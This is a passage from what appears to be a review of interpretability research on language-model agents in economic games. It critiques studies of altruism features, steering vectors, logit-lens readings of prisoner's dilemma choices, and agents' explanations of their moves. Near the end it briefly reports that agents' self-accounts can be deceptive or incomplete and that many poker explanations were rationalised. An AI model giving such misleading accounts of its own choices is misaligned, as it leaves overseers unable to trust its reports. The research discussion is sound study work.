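The comparison is a little less damaging than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another, useful direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder's reconstructions explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training. The type of autoencoder also matters. On artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, three types recovered 7–9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%.

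### Finding features for generosity

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (April 2026, revised in October) uses OpenSAE to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays the dictator game. The model had $100 to divide with another player and had to answer with a single whole number. The prompt described the model as "a generous decision maker", "a selfish decision maker" or just "a decision maker".

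The researchers calculated the average gift from the model's next-token probabilities instead of sampling answers. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged the amounts, weighted by probability. For example, if "50" had a probability of 0.6, "40" had 0.2, and the other tokens were not valid amounts, the two probabilities would be rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and the average gift would be 0.75 × $50 + 0.25 × $40 = $47.50.

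The model gave 49.1% as a generous decision maker, 22.1% as a selfish one and 46.4% with no persona. Human dictators give about 28% on average, so the selfish persona was the closest to people. Adding the word "generous" raised giving by only 2.7 percentage points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. The selfish persona therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the contrast that the researchers used to find features for altruism.

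To find the features, they subtracted the activations at the last token of the selfish prompt from those at the last token of the generous one. They scored each feature by how far this difference, δ, pointed along the feature's direction:

Aᵢ = δ · dᵢ

The researchers repeated this for eight variations of the prompts, which changed the sum of money, the wording of the task, or the adjectives ("prosocial" for "generous", "egoistic" for "selfish"). They kept a feature only if it was among the 1,000 highest-scoring active features in its layer for every pair of prompts and its score always had the same sign. From these, they selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores, or 0.024% of all the features in the model's 32 layers. Most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

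The variations help rule out features that depend on the word "selfish" or the sum of $100. They can't rule out features that represent the character in the prompt, because every pair contrasts a generous character with a selfish one.

The score also measures how well a feature aligns with the difference, not how much the feature's activity changes. In the earlier example, if δ is (3, 4), the feature with direction (1, 0) scores 3, even though the third feature alone can account for the whole difference. Some of the 2,048 candidates may therefore be equally active under both prompts. Another source of error is that THU-KEG trained OpenSAE on the base version of Llama, while the study used the version Meta trained further to follow instructions.

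### What "System 1" and "System 2" mean here

Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, intuitive thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. The altruism study uses these names to sort its features by the kinds of question that activate them.

The researchers took 30 questions from each of six benchmarks. Three, which they called System 1 tasks, asked about common misconceptions, social stereotypes and the tone of film reviews. The other three contained mathematical word problems and other questions that require several steps. If a feature was active on S₁ questions of the first group and S₂ of the second, its position was

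D = (S₂ − S₁)/(S₂ + S₁)

A feature that was active on 6 questions in the first group and 54 in the second would have a D of 0.8. After dropping features that were rarely active on any benchmark, the researchers ranked the rest by D. They called the 327 features in the lowest third System 1 features and the 328 in the highest third System 2 features.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism* states that these labels summarise activity on benchmarks and do not imply human-like thought. This caution is justified because a feature that detects numbers, or the word "half", will be active on mathematical problems and so count as System 2, although detecting a number takes no deliberation. The model also answers with a number straight away, without written reasoning, so both groups of features are active in the same pass through the same layers, and neither belongs to a slower process.

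Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (This is a different Ma from the one who steered "gender".) They selected features that were much more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into the ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and data, this activated 45–90% of the features if small effects are counted, and 23–66% if only large effects are.

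The researchers then tested 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. A language model wrote texts that activated these features without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. By the researchers' strict definition, none of the features reliably tracked reasoning, though information about reasoning may still be spread over many features. If features chosen for their link to reasoning mostly detect typical wording, a feature's activity alone is weak evidence for labelling it "System 2".

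The altruism study also looked at the words that each feature makes more likely as output, using the logit lens, which translates a direction inside the model into the words it favours. These are some of its examples:

| Layer | Group | Words the feature favours | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | System 2 | intermediate, middle | Fairness |
| **23** | System 2 | split, 50 | Fairness |
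| **28** | System 2 | zero, 0 | Self-interest |
| **24** | System 1 | barely, lowest, completely | Self-interest |
| **24** | System 1 | hate, hatred | Negative feeling |
| **21** | System 1 | fun, happiness, happy | Positive feeling |

A feature is labelled if any of its ten top words matches a hand-made word list. "0", "small" and "cannot" count as self-interest, while "40", "50" and "60" count as fairness. Of the features labelled as self-interest or fairness, 67.4% are labelled as self-interest, and 89.9% of those labelled as feelings are negative. The study suggests that the model may be closer to avoiding guilt than to seeking satisfaction. A simpler explanation is that "selfish" and "egoistic" are disapproving words, so prompts that contain them are likely to activate negative features.

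### Replacing selected features

To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They recorded each selected feature's activity under the selfish prompt, then ran the generous prompt and replaced those features' activity with the recorded values at the same layers and positions. The generous prompt itself did not change, so any change in giving had to come from the replacement. They also did the reverse, patching activity from the generous prompt into the selfish one.

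Replacing all 2,048 features moved giving strongly towards the level of the other persona. Replacing only the 655 System 1 and System 2 features had nearly the same effect, while replacing the remaining 1,393 had little effect. Under the generous prompt, replacing the System 2 features cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the System 1 features and 0.6 points for an equal number of randomly chosen unclassified features.

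The comparison sets show that changing an arbitrary few hundred of the candidates is not enough, but these sets match the System 2 features only in number. About three quarters of the unclassified features were left out of the sorting because they were rarely active on the benchmarks, and their activity may also differ less between the two prompts. System 2 features were more common in layers 21–26, which are closer to the output than layers 13–20, where System 1 features were more common. A fairer comparison would match the sets by layer and by how much their activity changes between the prompts.

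The System 2 features may have had more effect because several of those in the table favour "50", "split" or "0", which are close to the answers the model has to give. Patching such features may change which number the model writes without changing how it weighs the other player's interests. This reading fits the study's other patching results, in which features labelled as fairness or self-interest changed giving substantially, while those labelled as feelings had little effect.

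### From a cause to an explanation

The patching result establishes that these features can change giving. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding from such a result that the features are the mechanism, because other parts of the model may be able to produce the same change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a behaviour by copying activations from a run that has it shows that those activations are sufficient, while breaking it by copying activations from a run that lacks it suggests that the original ones were necessary.

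By that standard, patching selfish values into the generous run tests more than necessity, because it did more than remove generosity. Giving fell from 49.1% to about 38.8%, well below the 46.4% that the model gave with no persona, so the patch must also have added some of the selfish persona's influence. The drop was still only 38% of the 27-point difference between the two personas, so the System 2 features by themselves transmit less than half of that influence.

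Patching can also put a model into internal states that never arise in normal use. The researchers copied several hundred feature values from a selfish run into a generous one, a combination that did not come from any real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often produce activations outside a model's natural range. These can activate hidden pathways that make a hypothesis look right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) discusses earlier work in which patching succeeded through a pathway that is normally dormant.

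The study does not directly test whether the features explain giving when there is no persona. Under the neutral prompt, it adds to the activations but does not remove the features' contribution. If giving stayed near 46% after that removal, something else would be responsible for it, even though the features can push it up or down. It would also help to know whether the features become more active when the model gives more for other reasons, such as a change in the amount of money or the recipient's wealth.

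Persona wording is a concern for the same reason. The researchers measured activations at the end of the prompt, many words after "selfish", so the features are not just detectors of that word. But they may encode "the character I am playing is selfish", information that would be mostly absent when the prompt has no character. Inserting that information would reduce giving, just as writing it in the prompt does, but would not explain why the model gives nearly half by default.

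### The same vector in other games

Patching needs a matching run to copy from. To steer without one, the researchers combined the changes in the 655 features into a vector for each layer:

f = Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ

Here Δfᵢ is the feature's activity under the generous prompt minus its activity under the selfish one. They added αf to the residual stream while the model answered a prompt with no persona. Setting α to 1 adds the recorded difference between the two personas, as far as these features capture it. Between −3 and 3, raising α moved giving towards an equal split, and lowering it moved giving towards nothing.

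The vector had similar effects in games that were not used to construct it. In the trust game, agents invested an average of 16.4% of the money without steering, 43.2% at α = 1 and 2.8% at α = −1. Positive steering also raised contributions to a public pot, offers in the ultimatum game, and gifts in dictator games where the recipient got either a quarter of the amount given or four times that amount.

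This transfer suggests that the model uses some of the same features in several games, but those features may not concern generosity. In every game the model answered with a number, and a larger number counted as more generous or fairer. A vector that made larger amounts more likely would produce the same results. Asking the model how much it would *keep* would distinguish the two explanations, because a more generous model should then name a smaller number.

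Positive steering raised the smallest offer that a responder in the ultimatum game would accept, which fits altruism particularly badly. A purely generous responder would accept less, since rejecting an offer leaves the proposer with nothing. A responder who insists on equal shares would demand more, so "fairness" describes this result better than "altruism". A preference for larger numbers explains it as well as fairness does.

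As a placebo test, the researchers applied the vector to three puzzles to check whether it affected numerical answers in general. One puzzle asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. The answers hardly changed, which rules out a crude distortion of all numerical answers. However, each puzzle has one correct answer, while many divisions of $100 are reasonable. The vector may have little effect on a puzzle answer the model is confident of, but still change a less certain choice.

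A closer placebo would be a task in which the agent divides money without affecting anyone else. The study includes two such tasks, in which the agent splits $100 between today and next year or between a safe and a risky investment. But the study uses them to test preferences that may be related to altruism, so they do not serve as placebos.

The model's default behaviour in these games also casts doubt on the idea that a single generosity trait underlies its choices. Without steering, the model gave away 46.4% of the money in the dictator game, where nothing comes back, but invested only 16.4% in the trust game, where the money triples and some of it may come back. A generous player would have more reason to send money in the trust game. The dictator prompt asked the model to "divide" the money, while the trust prompt asked how much to "send", so the higher dictator-game figure may partly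 reflect an association between dividing and halves.

### Prompts, features and probes compared

Fan and colleagues compared feature steering to prompting and to the probe directions described in the previous section. They used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and four tasks: the choice between a sure 50 tokens and a gamble, the responder's decision in the ultimatum game, listing uses for a brick, and improving a stapler. Their 65,536 features came from the company Goodfire, whose researchers describe them in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024).

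They first listed the most active features in each task. In the gamble, the top two concerned decisions based on probability and choosing between options. The top features were much the same when a persona prompt made the agents gamble far more often, and a feature that stays the same can't explain such a large change in behaviour. Fan and colleagues take such features as evidence of the mechanism behind the agents' choices, but the most active features seem to describe what the text is about. A textbook on probability would probably activate them too.

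The researchers used the features' labels to choose which ones to steer. In the gamble, which paid its prize half the time and nothing otherwise, they boosted the features labelled "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal" and "Executing potentially risky operations that require caution". The table shows roughly how large the prize had to be before agents chose the gamble.

| Method | Prize needed, in tokens |
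|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 125 |
| **Persona: "slightly likes to take risks"** | 20–25 |
| **Two features, moderate boost** | 75 |
| **Two features, stronger boost** | 65–70 |
| **Probe direction** | Adjustable from 30 to 200 |
| **Request to reason before answering** | 140 |
| **Worked examples with reasoning** | 97–101 |

The last two rows come from a separate set of runs in which the prize needed without any intervention was about 100.

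Fan and colleagues stress that steering gives finer control than prompts, but controlling the switching point does not always mean controlling an attitude to risk. If the prize is below 50 tokens, the sure option is better even when the gamble pays out, so no taste for risk could justify gambling. The persona prompt and the strongest probe settings both led agents to gamble in such cases. They may have just drawn the agents to the option that the prompt called "Risky Option". Of the methods that increased gambling, only feature steering stayed within the range where gambling could make sense. Naming the options A and B would show how much of each effect depends on the label.

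The internal methods had less of an advantage in the ultimatum game, where worked examples also gave gradual control. Without intervention, agents started accepting offers at about 30 tokens out of 100, and a persona prompt lowered this to 10. The reported probe settings targeted thresholds between 30 and 60, so they mostly made the agents more demanding.

Fan and colleagues count accepting an offer as altruistic, but the "generous" vector in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism* made responders demand more. Vectors with similar names can therefore have opposite effects on the same decision.

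On the creative tasks, better prompts matched or outperformed feature steering. Five language models scored the answers from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced them. Boosting three creativity features lowered the average score by 0.23 for the brick and raised it by 0.45 for the stapler. A simple creative persona raised the scores by 0.04 and 0.34, respectively. Asking the model to reason first raised the brick score by 1.52, and combining reasoning with human examples raised it by 1.48. Combining a persona with reasoning raised the stapler score by 0.59.

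The difference for the brick is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.14 difference for the stapler is not. The researchers ran the stronger prompts on a different installation of the model, where the persona prompt alone raised the brick score by 0.49 instead of 0.04. The stapler difference is small compared with that discrepancy between installations.

Raising the probe's target from 3 to 9 raised creativity scores for the brick from about 4.0 to 8.2. This result can't be compared directly with the others, because only GPT-5 scored the answers, and it had also labelled the probe's training examples. The probe may have learned what GPT-5 rates highly as well as what makes an idea creative.

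Fan and colleagues conclude that features are useful for exploring what might be involved in a behaviour, and probes for adjusting a trait that researchers have already chosen. Probes also require far fewer resources. A probe needs hundreds of labelled examples, while THU-KEG estimates that training one autoencoder with 262,144 features takes about 30 days on a single high-end processor.

Feature steering can also damage parts of an answer that it was not meant to change. McGrath and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model about the Andromeda galaxy while boosting a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the model used pirate speech and got most facts right apart from the galaxy's size. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the language model that judged the answers still scored them highly. Steering could likewise make a simulated agent more altruistic but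 also cause it to make mistakes about the payoffs, and a judge that checked only for altruism might miss those mistakes.

The feature library may limit some simulations. McGrath and colleagues removed about 3.5% of the features because they were harmful or never active. Most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of crime. Researchers studying why a simulated guard becomes abusive may need some of the removed features.

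Both studies test single agents. The other player in the dictator game never acts, and the "3 other players" in the public goods game are only described in the prompt. In a repeated game with real partners, several rounds of free-riding by the others might cancel the vector's effect, or the steered agent might keep contributing and change what the others do.

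## Tracing cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from words to group outcome

Steering toward generosity changes what one agent does in one decision. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried to trace a behaviour further, from the words in a prompt, through a model's activations, to the play of two models against each other. They released the study in April 2026 and revised it heavily in October, correcting or withdrawing several of its results.

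### Always cooperating or almost never

Two models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection). Each prompt lists all previous moves. Under "direct" prompting, the model must answer with one word. In a second condition it first reasons step by step, and in a third it reasons in private.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos score a game by its Nash distance, which is how far the players' overall record lies from the nearest equilibrium. Each player's record is a pair of numbers, the share of rounds in which the player cooperated and the share in which it defected. The only equilibrium here is mutual defection, or (0, 1) for both players. If the players cooperate in shares a and b of the rounds, their records differ from it by (a, −a) and (b, −b), and the distance is

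d = √(2a² + 2b²)

If two players always cooperate, the distance is √4 = 2, the maximum. If each cooperates in one round out of 50, a and b are both 0.02 and the distance is 0.04. The table shows the average distance when each model played a copy of itself.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-word answer** | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
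| **Private reasoning** | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

When answering in one word, the larger models cooperated every time in all ten runs. When they reasoned step by step, they mostly or always defected, so an inability to find that option does not explain their cooperation.

Nash distance measures only how often the players choose each action, which can mislead in other games. In matching pennies, one player wins when the coins match and the other when they differ, and at equilibrium both choose at random. When the program always picked the most probable word, two copies of Llama-3-70B switched between heads and tails in step. One won all 50 rounds, yet the distance was zero because each had played heads half the time.

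The table suggests that larger models cooperate more, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos are cautious about this because they tested only one model below 32 billion parameters. Bin Tareaf (2026) found evidence against the trend in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which ran 12 open-weight models through a ten-round dilemma with the same payoffs. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters cooperated in every round, and Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama-3-8B in the table, cooperated in 94% of rounds. (None of the 12 had a cooperation rate within the 20–50% that human studies report.) Size therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Llama-3-8B's defection may depend on its particular prompt.

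### Reading a choice layer by layer

A transformer normally converts its residual stream into word probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions gradually converged on its final answer.

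Lekeas and Stamatopoulos take the reading at the last token of the prompt and keep only the two words they care about:

Pₖ(Cooperate) = exp(cₖ) / [exp(cₖ) + exp(dₖ)]

Here cₖ and dₖ are the scores the conversion gives to "Cooperate" and "Defect" after layer k. Equal scores give 0.5, and a 3-point lead for "Cooperate" gives about 0.95.

They applied the lens to Llama-3-8B on 50 prompts, each with an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected. The model's layers are numbered from 0 to 31. The average reading favoured "Defect" up to layer 23. The reading for "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the last layer, where the reading is the model's actual output for these two words.

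Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a "cooperative override". On their account, the model favours the equilibrium through the first three quarters of its layers, then an impulse to cooperate takes over, and the final layer determines how much of that impulse remains.

The first part of this account is the weakest. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining such methods to non-experts, cautions that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses or will output. Van Duijn and colleagues find the lens informative in roughly the last third of a network but often unreadable in early layers, whose activations are not yet in the output format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* finds that the readings are also biased towards some words until the very end of the network.

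Comparing only two words hides these problems. Suppose an early layer gives "Defect" a probability of 0.0002 and "Cooperate" 0.0001. The comparison then gives defection 67%, although nearly all the probability is on other words. The early lean towards defection may therefore reflect the two words themselves rather than the game. Applying the lens to text that doesn't involve a game would test this, as would using the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer.

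Models seem to settle on many kinds of answer in their late layers, so the timing of the rise isn't special either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident errors, found that the gap between a model's two highest-scoring words stayed near zero for the first 85% of the layers and then grew to more than 4 points within three layers. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), where a model had to avoid a particular word, successes and failures also separated only in the last few layers. The sharp reversal at the last layer is the more distinctive part of the result.

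That reversal may come from training the model to follow instructions. In the version of Llama-3-8B without this training, "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by layer 13, reached about 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and never fell back, so the preference for "Cooperate" existed before instruction training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbed it from human writing with a mostly cooperative tone, but they offer this as an interpretation. The base-model readings also come from an older procedure that they have since replaced for their main results.

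There is a more basic doubt about what the readings measure. The lens prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the lens took its readings before the model had done any. The prompts also lacked the chat formatting used in actual games. When Llama-3-8B continued from such a prompt, it wrote "Please respond with your answer." The lens was therefore comparing two words that the model was not about to write. The readings agree with how the model plays, but they do not record the decision it makes in a game.

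### The larger models don't fit the pattern

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found the late rise in the two larger models they examined with the lens. The final reading for "Cooperate" was 0.821 in Llama-3-70B and 0.589 in Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 0.393 in the small model. They argue that ranking the three models by the size of the last-layer correction gives the same order as ranking them by their behaviour under step-by-step prompting.

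Their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading, but with step-by-step reasoning its Nash distance was 0.00, which means mutual defection, not full cooperation as the argument assumes. Qwen2.5-72B cooperated the most in that condition, but its reading was the middle one of the three. With one-word answers, both larger models cooperated in every round. Their readings are therefore on the right side of one half, but a tie can't confirm a ranking. Even a perfect match would have been modest evidence, since three models fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

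The reading for Llama-3-70B also changed a lot between versions of the study. It was 0.452, on the side of defection, in the earlier version, and rose to 0.821 after the revision changed the prompts and corrected how the code processed the activations.

### Steering and clamping

The lens provides only observational evidence. To test for causes, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took a direction v in Llama-3-8B, computed as the mean difference between contrasting prompts at layer 22. All their interventions used this same vector.

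They first steered the model by adding a multiple of v at layers 20, 22 and 24, at every token. A strength of −5 raised the share of "Defect" to 99.5%, and a strength of 10 raised "Cooperate" to 82%. However, the model's text was already garbled at a strength of 10, and at 40 it only repeated a foreign character.

Clamping is a gentler intervention. Steering adds the same amount to whatever is there, while clamping sets the amount along the direction to a chosen value c:

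h̃ = h − (h · v)v + cv

The middle term removes the component of the activations h along the unit vector v, and the last term adds c times v. For example, if h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and c = 10, the result is (10, 4). The researchers did this at one layer and only at the last token. The probability of "Cooperate" was zero to three decimal places with c at −30 and about 0.93 with c at 30. Between those values, the probability rose with every increase in c, and the text stayed fluent throughout.

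This shows that changing one number at one point in the computation can decide which of the two words is ahead. However, one result suggests that the model may not rely on that number when it isn't steered. With c at zero, which deletes the component, the reading was 0.389, compared with 0.376 for the unsteered model on the same prompts. The study's table labels the 0.389 row "None", so it could be another run without intervention, but then the two readings should have been identical. If c was really clamped to zero in that row, the model makes nearly the same choice without the component.

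Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tried three random directions and repeated their extraction on three new sets of prompts. The table gives the probability of "Cooperate", which is about 0.39 without intervention.

| Direction | Steered at −5 | Steered at 10 | Clamped at −30 | Clamped at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored direction** | 0.005 | 0.821 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| **Average of new extractions** | 0.027 | 0.229 | 0.037 | 0.262 |
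| **Random direction A** | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| **Random direction B** | 0.128 | 0.684 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| **Random direction C** | 0.566 | 0.188 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Random directions A and C have quite consistent effects. Negative values raise cooperation and positive values lower it, under both steering and clamping. Only B fits the researchers' description of the random directions as erratic and inconsistent in sign. The sign of a random vector is arbitrary, so if the researchers had drawn the opposites of A and C, both would look like cooperation directions. The stored direction still has a stronger effect at both ends of the range, but when two of three random vectors can also push the choice either way, the effect of clamping is poor evidence that the stored direction represents cooperation. Testing a few hundred random vectors would show how unusual its effect is, and clamping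 within the range that occurs on ordinary prompts would be a fairer test than using values as far apart as −30 and 30.

The new extractions pointed in almost the same direction as one another, with cosines of at least 0.979, but were nearly perpendicular to the stored direction. Steering with them also had different effects. A strength of 10 lowered cooperation on average, and clamping had much less effect. Repeating the extraction procedure therefore doesn't reproduce the vector that the main causal results depend on. As *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* warns, reliable steering doesn't show what a vector represents.

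### Looking for the parts responsible

The attention step in each layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 parts called heads. To test whether a few of them produce the override, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos selected the five that attended most to the opponent's past moves and ablated them, meaning they set the heads' output to zero. Ablating any single head changed the probability of "Cooperate" by at most 0.072, and ablating all five together changed it by 0.041.

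A small effect could also mean that the ablation code isn't working. This happened in the earlier version of the study, which reported an effect of exactly zero because the code never switched the heads off. The revision therefore includes a positive control, an intervention that should have a visible effect. Removing all 32 heads of layer 10 changed the probability by 0.220, so the code now works.

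Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the override is spread across the residual stream. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that these five heads, out of 1,024, are not responsible by themselves. They selected heads that track the opponent, but different heads may write "Cooperate" into the late layers. A small effect can also be misleading, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers remove one layer of attention heads, a later layer may take over its function. Setting a head's output to zero is also not a neutral deletion, since zero may lie far outside the values the head normally produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the size of that departure as a dose to be measured.

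Probes were even less informative. A probe on any layer could identify with perfect accuracy whether the opponent had cooperated or defected. But within each prompt the opponent made the same move in every round, so the probe only had to detect one repeated word. The earlier version had also reported that a probe could partly decode the equilibrium action. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos withdrew this result after finding that it came from mixing games played with two versions of their code. They can't repeat the test on the current prompts, because the model favours "Defect" on all 100 of them and a probe needs examples of both choices.

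### The effect depends on two words

The clearest result in the study can be seen without access to activations. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt one element at a time. The larger models kept cooperating when the prompt no longer named the game, when it no longer stated the equilibrium, and when the payoffs were rescaled. When neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", the constant cooperation stopped, and the late rise in the lens readings disappeared too.

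This is good evidence that the words, rather than the payoffs, trigger the behaviour, but it doesn't show why. "Cooperate" sounds like the nicer option, but "Cooperate" and "Defect" are also the standard terms in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can recognise the game from them even when the prompt doesn't name it. Labels such as "Help" and "Exploit" would keep the moral tone without the textbook association. Another useful test would give the name "Cooperate" to the action that pays more whatever the other player does. If the late rise moves with the word to that action, it has little to do with cooperation as a strategy.

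In tests of other models reported in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), describing the same payoffs in moral terms generally produced more cooperation than describing them in terms of game theory or risk. Some studies avoid this effect by giving the choices neutral names, as *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) does with "Option A" and "Option B".

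Neutral names don't remove every effect of presentation, though. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's published prompt lists "Cooperate" first.

One of the prompt changes raised Llama-3-8B's cooperation from 2% of rounds to all of them, but its lens readings kept the same shape. The override and its correction, at least as the lens measures them, therefore can't be what determines whether the model cooperates or defects.

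To see how the models play without familiar words, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and called the actions "Circle" and "Square". Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none.

Six of these games were social dilemmas, and the study reports that no model locked into cooperation in any of them, but its figures show exceptions. When the program drew words at random, Llama-3-8B had an average distance of 1.92 in one dilemma, so its two copies cooperated in about 96% of rounds. When the program always picked the most probable word, Qwen2.5-72B had a distance of 1.96 in another, or about 98% cooperation. Both models came much closer to equilibrium in other dilemmas, so they may have been biased towards one label or position, but Llama-3-8B certainly did not defect steadily under neutral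 labels.

The random games also undermine the study's main conclusion that the models are competent but a word-triggered circuit suppresses equilibrium play. If the words were only suppressing a skill, Llama-3-70B should have reached equilibrium without them, but it failed to do so in any of the 48 games. The step-by-step results in the prisoner's dilemma suggest that the models may still have the skill when they reason first, but that is different from forming a correct answer in the early layers that is then overridden.

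### One defector in a pair

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also had the four models play one another in all 12 ordered pairings. With one-word answers, pairs of different large models cooperated for the whole game, as copies of the same model had. When one player was Llama-3-8B, its defection ended the cooperation of whichever larger model it played.

This lowers both players' scores. Two cooperators earn 150 points each over 50 rounds, while two players who always defect earn 50 each. Llama-3-8B would have earned 250 if its partner had kept cooperating, but the partner would have earned nothing. By defecting in return, the partner gets 1 point a round.

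The larger models stop cooperating with a partner that defects, as a person playing tit for tat would. The study describes this as contagion in mixed populations, but the agents are in pairs. Contagion would require the larger model to go on to defect against a third agent that had not defected against it.

In larger groups, a single defector doesn't always win out. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five play a public goods game in which the agents could send one another messages. Qwen Plus contributed nothing when it played with copies of itself and could not communicate. In a group with four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no manager to punish anyone, agents contributed something in 99.5% of cases over 20 rounds. If Qwen had contributed nothing there, the figure could not have exceeded 80%, so the majority must have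 changed the defector's behaviour. (The measure is generous, since a single token out of 20 counts as cooperation.)

Groups with both Qwen and Grok, another model that rarely contributed by itself, did worse without a manager, and those two models' contributions drifted towards zero. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain one defector but not two. But their figures don't show defection spreading to the other agents. Without a manager, the cooperation rate in mixed groups with Qwen fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points, and one agent in five could cause a fall of that size alone. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a growing share of selfish agents eventually ruined the group's welfare, but how fast depended on the model and the game.

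A pair is the extreme case because the defector's partner interacts with no one else. The difference between these studies may come from group size, communication, or the models, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

The internal account explains very little of the pair result. The larger model, Llama-3-70B, switches from cooperation to defection, but all the steering, clamping and ablation were done on Llama-3-8B, which defects from the start. The only internal measurement of Llama-3-70B that bears on the switch conflicts with its behaviour. On prompts that showed only mutual defection, its final lens reading was still 0.821 for "Cooperate", while in live games a defecting partner made it defect. The missing chat formatting may explain the discrepancy, but if it does, the lens readings can't be used to explain the live games.

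An interaction-level explanation works better and needs less detail. The harness adds each defection to the partner's prompt, and the partner becomes less likely to cooperate. Researchers could confirm this by giving Llama-3-70B fixed histories with different numbers of defections, in the same format as the live games, and measuring how often it cooperates after each. They could then use a table of these rates, like the one for the naming game, to predict how a pairing would unfold.

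Connecting the two levels would require an intervention during play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured the effects of steering and clamping only on the next word after a fixed prompt, so no altered model played with a partner. Clamping Llama-3-8B towards cooperation during a game would show whether its partner keeps cooperating as well. A more informative experiment would find a direction in Llama-3-70B that changes as its partner defects, hold it at its earlier value, and test whether the model keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects.

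## What agents say and what their activations show when peers disagree

Researchers could also ask the larger model why it stopped cooperating. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue that being able to ask makes groups of language-model agents unusually easy to study. Earlier simulations of artificial life were easy to interpret because their units were simple, such as grid cells that each follow a small table of rules. Language models are too complex to interpret that way, but they communicate with each other in ordinary language and can answer questions about what they did.

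Najarro and colleagues list six ways to gather evidence about an agent. Researchers can record its behaviour, trace an output to parts of the input, look for readable features in its activations, work out its internal circuits, follow the traces it leaves in shared files and tools, or question it. They warn that an agent's own account can be deceptive or incomplete, so it needs support from other kinds of evidence.

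A model asked for its reasons produces the answer in the same way as any other output. It can infer a plausible motive from the transcript in its prompt, as an outside reader would, perhaps without any access to the computation behind the original choice. Najarro and colleagues cite evidence that models have some ability to report on their internal states, but describe that ability as limited and dependent on context.

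### Checking stated reasons

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' explanations in poker, where the software provides facts to check them against. Six language models played against one another and against five programs with fixed styles. Before each move, an agent wrote a short reason and committed to an action. It also kept a profile of every opponent, rating traits such as aggressiveness from 0 to 1. An auditing model then compared the reason with the move and with facts such as the chance of winning the hand.

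The auditor classed 31% of the reasons as rationalised before any shared cards appeared and 61% after the first ones did. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. But the audit flags reasons that contradict the cards or the move, or that leave out something relevant, so an agent could fail by honestly reporting a bad reason or pass by inventing a good one. A second audit with fixed rules flagged all 278 high-risk moves, which suggests that its results at least partly reflected the quality of play.

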